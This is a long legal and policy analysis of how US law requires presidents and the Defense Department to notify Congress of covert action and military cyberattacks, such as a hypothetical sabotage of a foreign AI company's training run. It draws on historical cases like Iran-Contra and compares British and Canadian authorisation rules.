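Three sections of Title 10 govern reports to the defense committees about military cyber operations. Two of them, sections 395 and 396, would not apply if the president had issued a finding and treated the attack as covert action.

Under section 395, the defense secretary must give the committees written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it. The U.S. Code defines that term in several steps. The armed forces must carry out the operation. They must intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, or not in hostilities that it has publicly acknowledged. The operation must then have a medium or high rating on at least one of these measures:

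- estimated or actual collateral effects, meaning effects on people or systems other than the target
- the intelligence that the United States might gain or lose
- the probability of political retaliation
- the probability of detection, if the planners want to avoid it

The secretary can also decide that an operation is sensitive without such a rating. Version B would surely have at least a medium probability of retaliation. But none of the measures concerns the reliability of the forecast that prompted the attack, so the committees could receive notice of a well-planned operation against a company that had never been close to a dangerous capability.

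A cyberattack on a private company may also not count as "against" a country. Congress specified that a country includes its armed forces and its proxy forces elsewhere, but did not mention its businesses. The secretary's power to call an operation sensitive replaces only the ratings, so the operation must still be against a country. The better argument for notice is that the president would be attacking the company because of what its model could do for the rival state. Officials who gave that reason would find it hard to tell Congress that the country was not the target.

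Even if section 395 applies, it is unclear when the 48 hours begin. Suppose Cyber Command starts on 4 March 2027, as the CIA did in the earlier timetable for version A. If it stops the run that day, the notice is due by 6 March. If it slowly degrades the model until 26 March, the department could argue that the operation ended that day and the notice is due by 28 March. By then the rival might have found the sabotage and retaliated. However, if somebody discloses the operation without authorisation, the secretary must tell the committees immediately, as far as practicable.

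Section 395 may not cover the months of work before an attack. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the section would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for conventional military ones. Similarly, if Cyber Command broke into the company's network in January and did nothing there until March, it might treat the break-in as preparation that required no notice. That would be the best time for Congress to ask questions, because nobody would yet have damaged anything.

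Section 396 covers cyber capabilities that the military intends to use as weapons. The secretary must tell the defense committees within 48 hours after the military uses one that a military department has approved under international law. The committees also receive the combined results of the legal reviews every quarter. Congress did not limit the 48-hour rule to attacks on countries, so it could require notice of version B even if section 395 did not. But if Cyber Command ruined the run with stolen passwords and ordinary commands, officials might say that they had not used a weapon and that the rule did not apply.

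The third rule, section 484, leaves fewer gaps. DeVine explains that it requires senior defense officials or their representatives to brief the defense committees every quarter on all offensive military cyber operations, including secret ones, and on significant defensive ones. The briefing must describe the operations, name the commands involved and give an overview of the legal authority. An attack in March would have to appear in a briefing on the first quarter, but that briefing could not take place until the quarter had ended, when the run would already have missed its planned completion date.

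These rules have one advantage over limited notice, because the four defense committees have far more members than the Gang of Eight and control the military's budget. But their expertise is mostly in weapons, troops and spending. None of these rules requires the department to tell the intelligence committees, which are better placed to question a secret forecast about a foreign company. DeVine suggested that Congress might examine whether its existing arrangements keep the intelligence committees informed enough about sensitive military cyber operations.

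### Recent defense acts

Congress does not appear to have changed these reporting rules since it rewrote the definition in section 395 in January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no amendment to them and no rule for American sabotage of other countries' AI. The act does bar the use of funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, and it directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

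The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. Neither its summary of the cyberspace title nor the Senate committee's summary mentions any change to the notices that Congress receives about cyberattacks. The Senate summary does list an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources to handle its expanding authorities. A late amendment to the final act could still change the notice rules.

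### An acknowledged cyberattack

Version C has almost the same formal procedure as version B. The president or the defense secretary approves it, and the reporting rules in sections 395, 396 and 484 can apply because none of them is limited to secret operations. Public acknowledgement makes a much bigger difference than the procedure does, because members of Congress who received no notice could still demand hearings, AI researchers could dispute the forecast, and the company could show what it had been building.

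If the United States acknowledged the operation, the rival government might feel that it had to respond publicly, whereas it could ignore an attack that neither side discussed. The United States would also reveal that it had access to the company's network, and might lose access to others. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy in some cases, but they do not justify telling members of Congress with security clearances about version B only afterwards.

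### A missile strike and the War Powers Resolution

Version D needs neither a finding nor a notice under the cyber rules. Its main statutory limit is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto in 1973. Before sending American forces into hostilities, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance". The president must also send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours, and end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days if troops need that time to withdraw safely.

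A strike on a data centre might last ten minutes, so the 60-day limit would never take effect. The Justice Department has also argued that a president may use force without Congress's prior approval if it serves important national interests and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of war. It took this position when President Obama joined the bombing of Libya in 2011, and used similar reasoning in 2018 to defend missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites. The argument concerns the Constitution and does not remove the duty to report to Congress.

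Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in 2011 that the Libyan campaign did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution's 60-day rule, partly because American forces were in little danger and the conflict was unlikely to escalate. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly made a similar claim about its strikes on suspected drug boats, whose crews could not hit back at American forces. By that reasoning, a missile launched from hundreds of miles away might not involve hostilities either.

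The claim is weak for version D. Congress made no exception for short attacks, and the duties to consult and report arise when forces enter hostilities, however soon they leave. Koh's own factors also weigh against the claim if the data centre is in China, which could retaliate against American bases or cities. A president who thinks the model could decide which country dominates the other can hardly assume that China would treat the model's destruction as a minor incident.

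Congress would still have trouble stopping the strike. If the president consulted a few leaders an hour beforehand, they would have no vote. After the strike, Congress could pass a resolution against further attacks, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Another reporting rule might apply if the president called the strike self-defence. According to DeVine's summary, the law on sensitive military operations covers acts of self-defence outside a declared theatre of conflict and requires notice to the defense committees within 48 hours.

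The War Powers Resolution probably adds little to versions B and C, because it concerns sending armed forces into hostilities, and a hacker can work from a base in Maryland without being sent anywhere. Congress provided in 2018 that section 394 does not alter the Resolution, so lawyers could still argue that a cyberattack that killed people or destroyed a power plant counted as hostilities. The executive branch would be unlikely to agree if nobody fired back.

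### The two routes compared

The CIA route gives Congress a better chance to influence the decision, as long as the president does not delay notice. More members may eventually learn of an operation sent through the military, and everyone learns of an open attack. The table assumes that officials follow the rules and that section 394 covers version B.

| Question | CIA sabotage (version A) | Secret military cyberattack (version B) | Open military attack (versions C and D) |
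|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The president, in a finding | The president or the defense secretary, under a classified process | The president or the defense secretary for a cyberattack, and the president for a missile strike |
| Who outside the executive knew beforehand? | Both intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight, unless the president delayed notice | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody for a cyberattack, and for a missile strike whichever members of Congress the president consulted |
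| Could they stop it? | They had no veto, but could object in private and threaten later funding | No, although the defense committees could restrict money for later operations | No, although Congress could try to prevent further attacks |
| Who can be made to answer afterwards? | The president and the CIA, in secret, to the members who received notice | The defense secretary and Cyber Command, in secret, to the defense committees | The president, the defense secretary and their commanders, in public hearings and at elections |

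## How often the notification rules have been followed

Congress hears about CIA sabotage earlier than about a military cyberattack only if the president gives notice on time. Since 1974, when Congress first required reports on covert action, presidents have sometimes given less notice than the law required. In one case, members learned of an operation from the press. The known failures show which excuses officials used and how Congress found out, but it is much harder to tell how common they are.

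### Early operations and the Iran hostages

In 1948 the CIA briefed several leaders of its oversight subcommittees before secretly supporting noncommunist parties in Italy's election. Britt Snider, who wrote the CIA's history of its relations with Congress, *The Agency and the Hill*, found no document proving that anyone formally briefed the subcommittees on a specific operation between that election and spring 1961. He thought it reasonable to assume that informal briefings took place. After the 1953 coup in Iran, the *New York Times* reported a Soviet accusation that American agents had organised it, but there is no evidence that the agency's overseers in Congress asked about it. No law required the CIA to notify Congress at the time, so any failure to do so was not a violation.

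By 1980 a law did require notice to Congress. A Congressional Research Service study recounts that President Carter withheld advance notice of two operations in Iran that year. One was the failed attempt to rescue the embassy hostages, and the other brought out six Americans who had taken refuge with Canadian diplomats. The study treats both as covert actions because neither aimed to collect intelligence. Carter's CIA director briefed the intelligence committees only afterwards, and most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy. Lives depended on it, and both operations were short. A president could make the same argument for withholding notice of version A, the CIA's secret sabotage of the training run, if an engineer inside the company was helping.

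### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

President Reagan's support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, began as a covert action that Congress knew about. In December 1982 Congress passed the first Boland Amendment, which barred the CIA and the Defense Department from equipping or training the rebels "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or provoking a military exchange between Nicaragua and Honduras. The amendment banned aid only for those purposes, so the administration could keep supporting the rebels by saying its own aim was to stop Nicaraguan arms shipments, even though some Contras openly wanted to overthrow the government.

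The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) describes what followed in unusual detail. Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America in January 1983 and found that the programme was growing beyond what the committee had understood it to be. In May the committee refused to approve more money until the president signed a new finding with clear objectives. Members thought a draft was too broad, and the administration revised it. On 20 September William Casey, the CIA director, and Secretary of State George Shultz presented the signed version to the committee. The committee then approved funds almost unanimously, and Congress capped the year's spending at $24 million. The new finding leaked a day after the September briefing, when an administration official discussed it with the *New York Times*.

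The CIA then mined Nicaragua's harbours. It briefed the House Intelligence Committee on 31 January 1984 but did not mention the mining to the Senate committee until 8 March, in one sentence of a two-hour meeting. The Senate committee's vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called the sentence "singularly obscure". Officials repeated much the same sentence on 13 March. Senator Claiborne Pell, who was not on the committee, had heard that mines were damaging ships and asked the committee for information. Its staff passed the question to the CIA. The reply, on 30 March, was the staff's first sign that the agency had directed the mining itself.

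The committee's chairman, Goldwater (1984), complained in an angry letter to Casey that he had spent the previous two weeks debating the programme's funding without knowing about the mining. Casey at first told CIA employees that the agency had met every legal requirement, but on 26 April he apologised to the committee and accepted that it had not received adequate information in time. One member, Jake Garn, did not think Casey had failed to notify it.

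In June Casey signed an agreement, with Reagan's approval, on how the CIA would report covert action. It required separate advance notice of any major step within an existing programme that was politically sensitive or could have serious consequences. The committee would also tell Casey which kinds of activity it wanted to hear about. Delays continued, and he later accepted fixed time limits for giving notice. In October Congress stopped all money for the rebels' military operations until 28 February 1985, after which both chambers would have to vote to resume it.

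Of the known cases, this one most closely shows what could go wrong in version A. The CIA could treat the sabotage of one AI company as another step under a broad finding, mention it briefly to the committees and later claim to have told them. The current rule requiring written notice of significant undertakings makes that harder.

### Iran-Contra

Reagan's staff responded to the ban on funding by finding money elsewhere. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) reported that the president, his national security adviser and the National Security Council staff secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries between June 1984 and early 1986. Private donors gave another $2.7 million. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a member of the staff, ran the operation through a private network with its own aircraft and Swiss bank accounts. Reagan approved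 no finding for it and nobody notified Congress. When members asked about press reports, officials assured them that the staff was obeying the law.

The second operation was the sale of missiles to Iran in exchange for American hostages in Lebanon. In summer 1985, about a year after Casey signed the agreement on reporting, Reagan authorised Israel to sell American-made missiles to Iran, again without a finding or notice to Congress. In early December he signed a finding that claimed to authorise a shipment made the previous month. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed that finding a year later because it would have embarrassed the president. Reagan signed another finding on 6 January 1986 and a third on 17 January, which authorised the United States to ship missiles directly. He decided not to tell Congress, on Poindexter's advice.

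Both operations became public by accident or through foreigners. An American captured by Nicaraguan troops admitted on 5 October 1986 that he had delivered supplies to the Contras, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales on 3 November, 290 days after the finding of 17 January and about fourteen months after Israel's first shipments.

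Poindexter and North said they had feared leaks. The investigating committees rejected this explanation because the two men had also deceived cabinet members, while foreign governments and private arms dealers knew what was happening. The committees concluded that the staff had really feared the outrage disclosure would cause. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had opposed the arms sales from the start, and the investigators thought the intelligence committees would probably have joined them. The Justice Department's argument that the president could choose when to notify Congress came only after the press had exposed the sales.

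It was difficult to hold anyone to account. Officials had shredded documents and Casey had died, so the investigators could not establish whether Reagan knew that profits from the missile sales had gone to the Contras. They still held him ultimately responsible. A grand jury indicted Weinberger in June 1992 for obstruction, perjury and false statements, but President George H. W. Bush pardoned him on 24 December, less than two weeks before his trial was due.

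Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* quotes the majority report's conclusion that the law was not deficient and that individuals had failed to obey it. The investigators still proposed changes, and the 1991 law adopted several of them, including written findings. It left out two that would have limited presidents more. One would have made every finding expire after a year unless the president renewed it. The other was the 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress, which the Reagan administration opposed. Under that deadline, Congress would have heard about version A by 3 March 2027, the day before the sabotage began.

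### Limited briefings on surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept, without court orders, communications into and out of the United States that it linked to al-Qaeda. Covert action law probably did not apply, because this was a surveillance programme. Secrecy News noted that Dennis Blair, director of national intelligence under President Obama, told the Senate that the programme was not covert action, so limited notice should not have applied. The case still shows what a few leaders can do with a secret briefing.

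Officials first briefed the chairs and senior opposition members of the two intelligence committees about the programme on 25 October 2001. They held 17 briefings for members of Congress and staff before the press revealed it in December 2005. Senator Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003, but his staff said he first heard about the programme that July (UPI, 2005). The same day, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in which he wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). Secrecy prevented him from consulting technicians or lawyers. He kept a copy of the letter in a secure place and released it once the programme was public.

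Republicans thought Rockefeller could have done more. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said senators had "significant tools" for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness" was not one of them. Cheney dismissed the letter in an interview excerpted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, saying that everyone in the crucial meetings had agreed to the programme and that nobody had objected.

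One of those meetings shows why such claims are hard to settle. By March 2004 senior Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the programme lacked legal support. On 10 March the White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later said the leaders' consensus was that the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, three of the four Democrats present, denied there was any such consensus.

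Roberts was right that Rockefeller had some power, including the power to complain to the president. But a senator who cannot consult a technician or a lawyer has little basis for deciding whether to use it. Since 2010, presidents have had to keep a record of notice, but it need not include what members said, so a future president could still claim that nobody objected.

### When Congress changed a covert action

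Congress has sometimes changed an operation without exposing a scandal first. Under President George H. W. Bush, the CIA was supplying weapons to rebels fighting Angola's Marxist government. Two Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee opposed the policy and wrote a bill with the chairman of the House subcommittee on Africa. Under the bill, the United States and the Soviet Union would both withdraw lethal aid as Angola moved towards free elections. The Senate Intelligence Committee, the full Senate and the president accepted the approach.

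A senior American official quoted in Just Security later said that the conditions had "a positive effect on both sides" and had helped negotiations for an election to succeed. The article's author had been the subcommittee's staff director, so he was describing his own work. Even so, the Angola case and the Senate committee's demand for a new Nicaragua finding in 1983 suggest that Congress can influence covert action when a programme lasts for years and needs new money. In Angola, members could also debate the policy openly, which helped. Version A, by contrast, would last about three weeks, draw on money the CIA already had and remain secret.

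### Venezuela and Iran, 2025–2026

In October 2025 President Trump confirmed that he had authorised CIA covert action in Venezuela. He gave no details, including when he had signed a finding or which members of Congress had received it. The operations could still be covert, because admitting that the CIA has permission to act is different from admitting a particular operation.

That month's best-known complaint about notice concerned military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. On 24 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wrote to the director of national intelligence. In the letter, published by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), they said that the committees had received "virtually no information" about the intelligence agencies' part in eight strikes, which had killed at least 34 people.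 They called this a clear violation of the duty to keep the committees fully and currently informed. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (2025) raised the count that day to ten strikes and at least 43 deaths.

The strikes were open military operations, and the letter did not mention the CIA's covert action authority. But it shows that the committees can lack information about the intelligence agencies' support for a military operation, even when the operation itself is public. If intelligence agencies secretly helped Cyber Command find a way into the AI company's network, the committees might lack information about that too.

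Later that month the administration gave a group of Republican senators a classified briefing on the legal case for the strikes and kept Democrats out, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing*. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said he had not known Democrats were excluded until he arrived and would not have done it that way. A White House spokeswoman replied that the Defense Department had already held nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes, with more to come, but her reply did not address the Democrats' complaint that they had not seen the legal justification.

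On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without telling Congress in advance. Trump said that members might have leaked the plan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that notice could have endangered the mission and the troops. He briefed the Gang of Eight two days later. Jacobson (2026) quoted the law professor Michael Glennon, who thought the raid clearly fell outside the definition of covert action. The law at issue was therefore the War Powers Resolution, which requires consultation with Congress. Even if the committees had been notified of covert CIA action in Venezuela, that notice would not have satisfied the duty to consult.

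The administration gave more warning before it joined Israel in attacking Iran on 28 February. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour earlier that week, then phoned them the night before the attack and reached seven of the eight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). The Armed Services committees were told after the strikes had begun. Accounts differ on the notice given for the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Washington Examiner reported that the Gang of Eight received no advance notice, while Jacobson wrote that the administration told Republicans but not Democrats.

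The February calls weaken the argument that telling even eight leaders is too dangerous, since American forces were at risk in that attack too. Secrecy may have mattered more in the Maduro raid, because its target could have fled. Version A is more like the raid in this respect, because the company could act on a warning.

### Comparing the cases

| Operation and type | Decision | Notice to Congress | Official reason or defence | Consequence |
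|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran hostage rescue (covert action) | By April 1980 | The intelligence committees, afterwards | Fear of leaks | The October 1980 law, which created limited notice |
| Mining of Nicaragua's harbours (covert action) | After the finding of September 1983 | House committee on 31 January 1984; Senate committee in passing on 8 and 13 March, in detail on 10 April | Casey said he had met the law, then apologised | A new reporting agreement, and an end to funding in October 1984 |
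| Secret support for the Contras (covert action) | From 1984, with no finding | None | Officials denied it, and later cited leaks | Investigations, prosecutions and the 1991 law |
| Arms sales to Iran (covert action) | Summer 1985; findings in December 1985 and January 1986 | None before the press reports of November 1986 | Fear of leaks, and later the president's freedom to choose the time | The same investigations and law |
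| Aid to Angolan rebels (covert action) | Continuing under George H. W. Bush | Members knew enough to legislate | None needed | Congress set conditions on lethal aid |
| Surveillance without court orders (probably not covert action) | October 2001 | Four committee leaders on 25 October 2001, then other small groups | Secrecy | A public dispute from December 2005; the programme ended in early 2007 |
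| CIA authority in Venezuela (covert action) | Confirmed in October 2025 | Not disclosed in Trump's confirmation | None given | Calls for the committees to investigate |
| Intelligence support for boat strikes (support for open military action) | By October 2025 | "Virtually no information", according to Warner and Himes | Nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes | A written demand for answers |
| Capture of Maduro (open military action) | By 3 January 2026 | None beforehand; Gang of Eight briefing on 5 January | Leaks and danger to the troops | A dispute over the War Powers Resolution |
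| Strikes on Iran (open military action) | By 28 February 2026 | Seven of the Gang of Eight the night before; Armed Services committees after the start | None needed for the leaders | The war became a major issue in the November elections |

Four of the covert actions in the table, all from 1980 to 1986, clearly involved late or missing notice. The table has no clear case from after the 1991 law, which could mean that the stricter law worked or that later failures have stayed secret. The recent disputes are mostly about military operations, so they are weak evidence of how presidents now report covert action. They do show an administration willing to leave the opposition party out of briefings and to cite leaks as a reason for telling nobody.

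### Operations that never became public

Known cases are a poor sample of covert actions. Snider used only operations that the government had already disclosed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed that most covert actions are never publicly debated while they are under way, and that the Contra programme was an exception partly because the rebels sought publicity. A small cyber operation has no comparable group seeking publicity.

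The public record could make presidents seem to break the notification rules more often than they do. An operation that the president reports properly and that succeeds may never become public, while one that the president hides can lead to protests from senators, hearings and a long report. But the record could also make presidents seem more compliant than they are, because fewer people know about an unreported operation and can reveal it.

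Suppose presidents failed to report 10 of 100 covert actions. If five of those 10 became public, along with five of the 90 reported actions, outsiders would know of 10 operations and might think that presidents broke the rules half the time. If none of the 10 became public, the presidents' record would look perfect. Nobody outside the government has the figures to tell which case is closer to the truth.

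The Congressional Research Service called the history of compliance with the Gang of Eight rules unclear. It asked whether presidents had reserved limited notice for operations as sensitive as Congress intended, whether they had explained why they limited notice, and whether the leaders had ever decided to inform the full committees. Answering these questions would require classified records.

The known cases still show that a determined White House can hide a covert action from Congress for months, even soon after promising to report more. Congress often learned the truth from damaged ships, captured crew or journalists. Secret sabotage of an AI model might not be exposed in any of these ways, so if a president chose not to report it, Congress would be less likely to find out than it was in the 1980s.

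### What the 2026 election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their vote. Vice President JD Vance also blamed the war for his party's defeat. Voters could punish the president's party for the war because they knew who had started it and could see its consequences, but they could not do the same for sabotage that the government successfully denied.

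From January 2027 Democrats will chair the intelligence and defense committees. They will decide which hearings to hold and can use their majorities to issue subpoenas. The Democratic chair of each intelligence committee will receive a signed copy of each finding. A Democratic Senate can also hold up Trump's nominees for senior CIA posts until officials answer its questions.

The two parties will still have four seats each in the Gang of Eight, so if the president chose limited notice for version A, the same number of Democrats would hear about it as before the election. They would still have no veto, and the president could still delay notice or have the military run the operation.

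Subpoenas work best when members of Congress already know what to ask for, and officials can resist complying. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair wanted a "swift and sure" way to make officials hand over documents and testify. A court fight over a subpoena can still take months, and by then the targeted training run would be long over.

The new majorities can also write limits on AI sabotage into spending bills. Their first regular budget will be for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October 2027, though they could add a limit to an earlier bill. The president could veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. A limit might become law as part of a much larger spending bill. Reagan accepted the Contra cut-off that way, but his staff then evaded it.

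Party control of Congress may matter less than how much attention members pay to covert action. In *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, Nedal and Schramm (2025) studied secret American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. They measured attention by how often members spoke about intelligence and covert action on the floor of Congress, and found that presidents authorised fewer of these operations when attention was high. The number fell before the reforms of the mid-1970s and rose again in the 1980s, when many of the new rules were still in force. Eisenhower used covert action freely even when Democrats controlled both chambers. They acknowledge that secret operations are hard to identify, and sabotaging a company is not the same as overthrowing a government, but the pattern suggests that a change of majority alone may not make much difference.

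Before any particular operation exists, the new Democratic chairs could ask for a promise that the president will report any sabotage of a foreign AI project to both full committees before it begins. The 1984 agreement is a precedent, because it let the Senate committee tell the CIA in advance which activities it wanted to hear about. But a determined president could break such a promise, as happened with the arms sales to Iran a year after Casey signed that agreement.

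## How other countries authorise sabotage abroad

If the CIA sabotages a foreign AI project, the president must at some point report it to members of Congress. British and Canadian ministers could approve the same operation without telling any legislator outside the government. But their laws have safeguards that American law lacks, including authorisations that expire and, in Canada, an outside body that publishes its reviews. Suppose each government receives the forecast about the foreign company on 1 March 2027 and wants its own hackers to secretly disrupt the training run.

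### United Kingdom

British officials would most likely rely on section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which covers acts abroad by the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Unlike the American statute, which restricts spending, section 7 protects officers from being prosecuted or sued in the United Kingdom for acts that a minister has authorised. In 2001 Parliament extended the section, which had applied only to MI6, to GCHQ and to acts done in Britain against equipment believed to be abroad, so it could cover a GCHQ officer who sabotaged the training run remotely from Britain.

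A secretary of state, usually the foreign secretary, signs the authorisation. The minister must be satisfied that the operation is necessary for one of the agency's functions and that arrangements exist to keep its likely consequences reasonable. GCHQ's functions include interfering with equipment to protect national security or "the economic well-being of the United Kingdom" where people abroad threaten it. A minister who doubted that a foreign AI model was dangerous might therefore still have a lawful ground for stopping it because it would ruin British companies.

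Section 7 does not ban killing or injury. It also doesn't expressly require the minister to consider whether diplomacy or another method would work. Parliament did include that requirement, along with a proportionality test, in section 5 of the same Act, which covers warrants to interfere with property.

The minister can authorise one act, a whole operation or any act of a described kind, so British authorisations can be as broad as American findings. But a British authorisation expires after six months unless the minister renews it, while an American finding has no end date unless the president sets one. In an urgent case a senior official can sign with the minister's express approval, and the authorisation then lasts only until the end of the fifth working day after signing. The minister must also cancel an authorisation once the acts it covers are no longer necessary.

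Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, to approve a minister's warrant for "equipment interference" to obtain communications or other information. In urgent cases, the approval can come within a few days after the warrant is issued. GCHQ would normally need such a warrant to hack the company from Britain and read its plans, but it could then wipe the model under section 7 without a judge's approval. British law can thus require more independent approval for reading the company's files than for destroying them. One break-in would often do both, and a judge asked to approve the reading might learn of the planned wiping, but section 7 does not guarantee this.

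The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the use of section 7 afterwards. In its 2017 annual report, the commissioner's office, IPCO, stressed that an agency must show the activity is necessary for one of its functions, while the government sets the agencies' priorities. The commissioner can therefore examine whether officials followed the law, but ministers decide whether a foreign AI model is worth attacking.

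Sending the operation through the military changes less in Britain than in the United States. The National Cyber Force, which Britain launched in 2020, combines staff from GCHQ, MI6 and the Ministry of Defence. The CyberWire describes its purpose as supporting the armed forces and disrupting threats. Under the 1994 Act, a military unit counts as part of GCHQ when a minister requires it to assist GCHQ, so soldiers in the joint force could attack the training run under the same authorisation as civilians. If the armed forces acted alone, the government could rely on its inherent power to deploy them, and no statute would require it to seek Parliament's approval.

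Parliament's oversight body is the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses whom Parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can investigate an operation on its own initiative only if it and the prime minister are both satisfied that the operation is over and that the matter is of significant national interest. It can also consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. As with delayed notice in the United States, slow sabotage would delay scrutiny, because the prime minister could say for months that the operation was still going on.

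### Canada

Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) expressly authorises its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), to carry out "active cyber operations". These can disrupt or interfere with the capabilities of a foreign individual, state, organisation or terrorist group as they relate to international affairs, defence or security. A foreign AI company is an organisation, so officials would not have to show that it worked for its government.

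Canada's defence minister can sign the authorisation only if the foreign minister has requested it or consented to it. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* calls this a "two-key" system. The foreign minister can consent orally and confirm it in writing later, so the procedure could easily be completed within three weeks.

CSE's chief must first apply in writing and set out the facts. The defence minister must then conclude that there are reasonable grounds to believe the operation is reasonable and proportionate, and that nothing else could reasonably achieve its objective. An application would be clearly incomplete if it did not address alternatives such as export controls or a direct approach to the company's government.

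Under these authorisations, CSE must not cause death or bodily harm intentionally or by criminal negligence. It also must not wilfully try to obstruct justice or democracy, or direct an operation at Canadians, anyone in Canada or computer infrastructure there. If the foreign company had rented servers in Montreal, CSE could not attack them. The ban on causing death or bodily harm would not cover every accident. If CSE cut off the data centre's electricity and patients died in a hospital on the same supply, whether it had broken the ban would depend largely on whether planners had known about the hospital or should have checked.

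Canada, like Britain, has stricter checks on spying than on sabotage. CSE received 13 ministerial authorisations in the year to March 2026. Nine went to the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve authorisations for intelligence collection and cybersecurity before they take effect. The other four were for foreign cyber operations, which do not need the commissioner's approval. CSE would therefore normally need a retired judge's agreement to copy the company's model but not to destroy it. The Act narrows this gap slightly by barring CSE from collecting information during a cyber operation unless a separate authorisation allows it.

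The figure of four authorisations a year doesn't show how many operations took place, because one authorisation can cover many. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body with access to secret material, examined the first authorisations, which ran until August 2020, in *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. It found that the ministers had approved "highly generalized" classes of activity, one of which could include almost anything that people do in cyberspace. The authorisations typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor". CSE's applications gave ministers examples of techniques, but CSE was not limited to those examples.

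Officials inside CSE then assessed each operation's risk, and a director approved the detailed plan. In the invented case, both ministers might have signed a broad authorisation months before anyone in Ottawa had heard of the company, leaving officials to choose it as a target. The reported American finding of 2018 raises the same problem. Canada's foreign ministry would still assess the diplomatic risk. Officials would surely hesitate to attack a leading AI company without going back to ministers, but the authorisations NSIRA examined did not clearly require them to go back.

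NSIRA also found no clear threshold between an active operation and a pre-emptive defensive one. CSE can carry out defensive operations to protect federal networks and other designated systems, and for those the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. An official could present sabotage as defence by arguing that the finished model would soon attack Canadian networks, and the foreign minister would then lose the power to refuse.

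NSIRA's second study, *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, used four detailed case studies to examine how the rules worked in practice. It concluded that the operations it reviewed were lawful, but found that CSE's applications had left out information the minister needed, such as how an operation could lead to intelligence collection under a different authorisation. This is useful evidence about accountability because an outsider checked what the decision-maker had been told and published the findings. But NSIRA redacted much of its first report and had not independently verified the information that CSE supplied for it.

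Members of Canada's parliament have less access. A committee of security-cleared parliamentarians can examine intelligence activities, but a minister can block its review of an ongoing operation by determining that the review would harm national security.

A Canadian government could also use its armed forces. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government or Cabinet authorises military cyber operations during missions (openparliament.ca). When CSE assists the armed forces, it acts under their legal authority and limits. The requirement for the foreign minister's consent and CSE's own ban on causing bodily harm might then not apply, so Canada also has a choice between intelligence and military routes.

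CSE has disclosed a few of its operations in outline. Working with allies and police in one of them, it disabled the computers of a ransomware group responsible for more than 25 incidents in Canada and deleted a large amount of stolen data. Wrecking a lawful foreign company's main project would be a very different use of the same power.

### Japan and Germany

Japan requires a stronger check before an operation but grants a much narrower power. Its parliament passed the active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*. Specially designated police officers may enter computers involved in a suspected cyberattack and disable the threat when they must act immediately to prevent serious harm. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, written while the bill was before parliament, explains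 that an independent commission must approve this beforehand, except in emergencies, when the police can notify it afterwards. Security Affairs quoted a similar description by the Kyodo news agency after the law passed.

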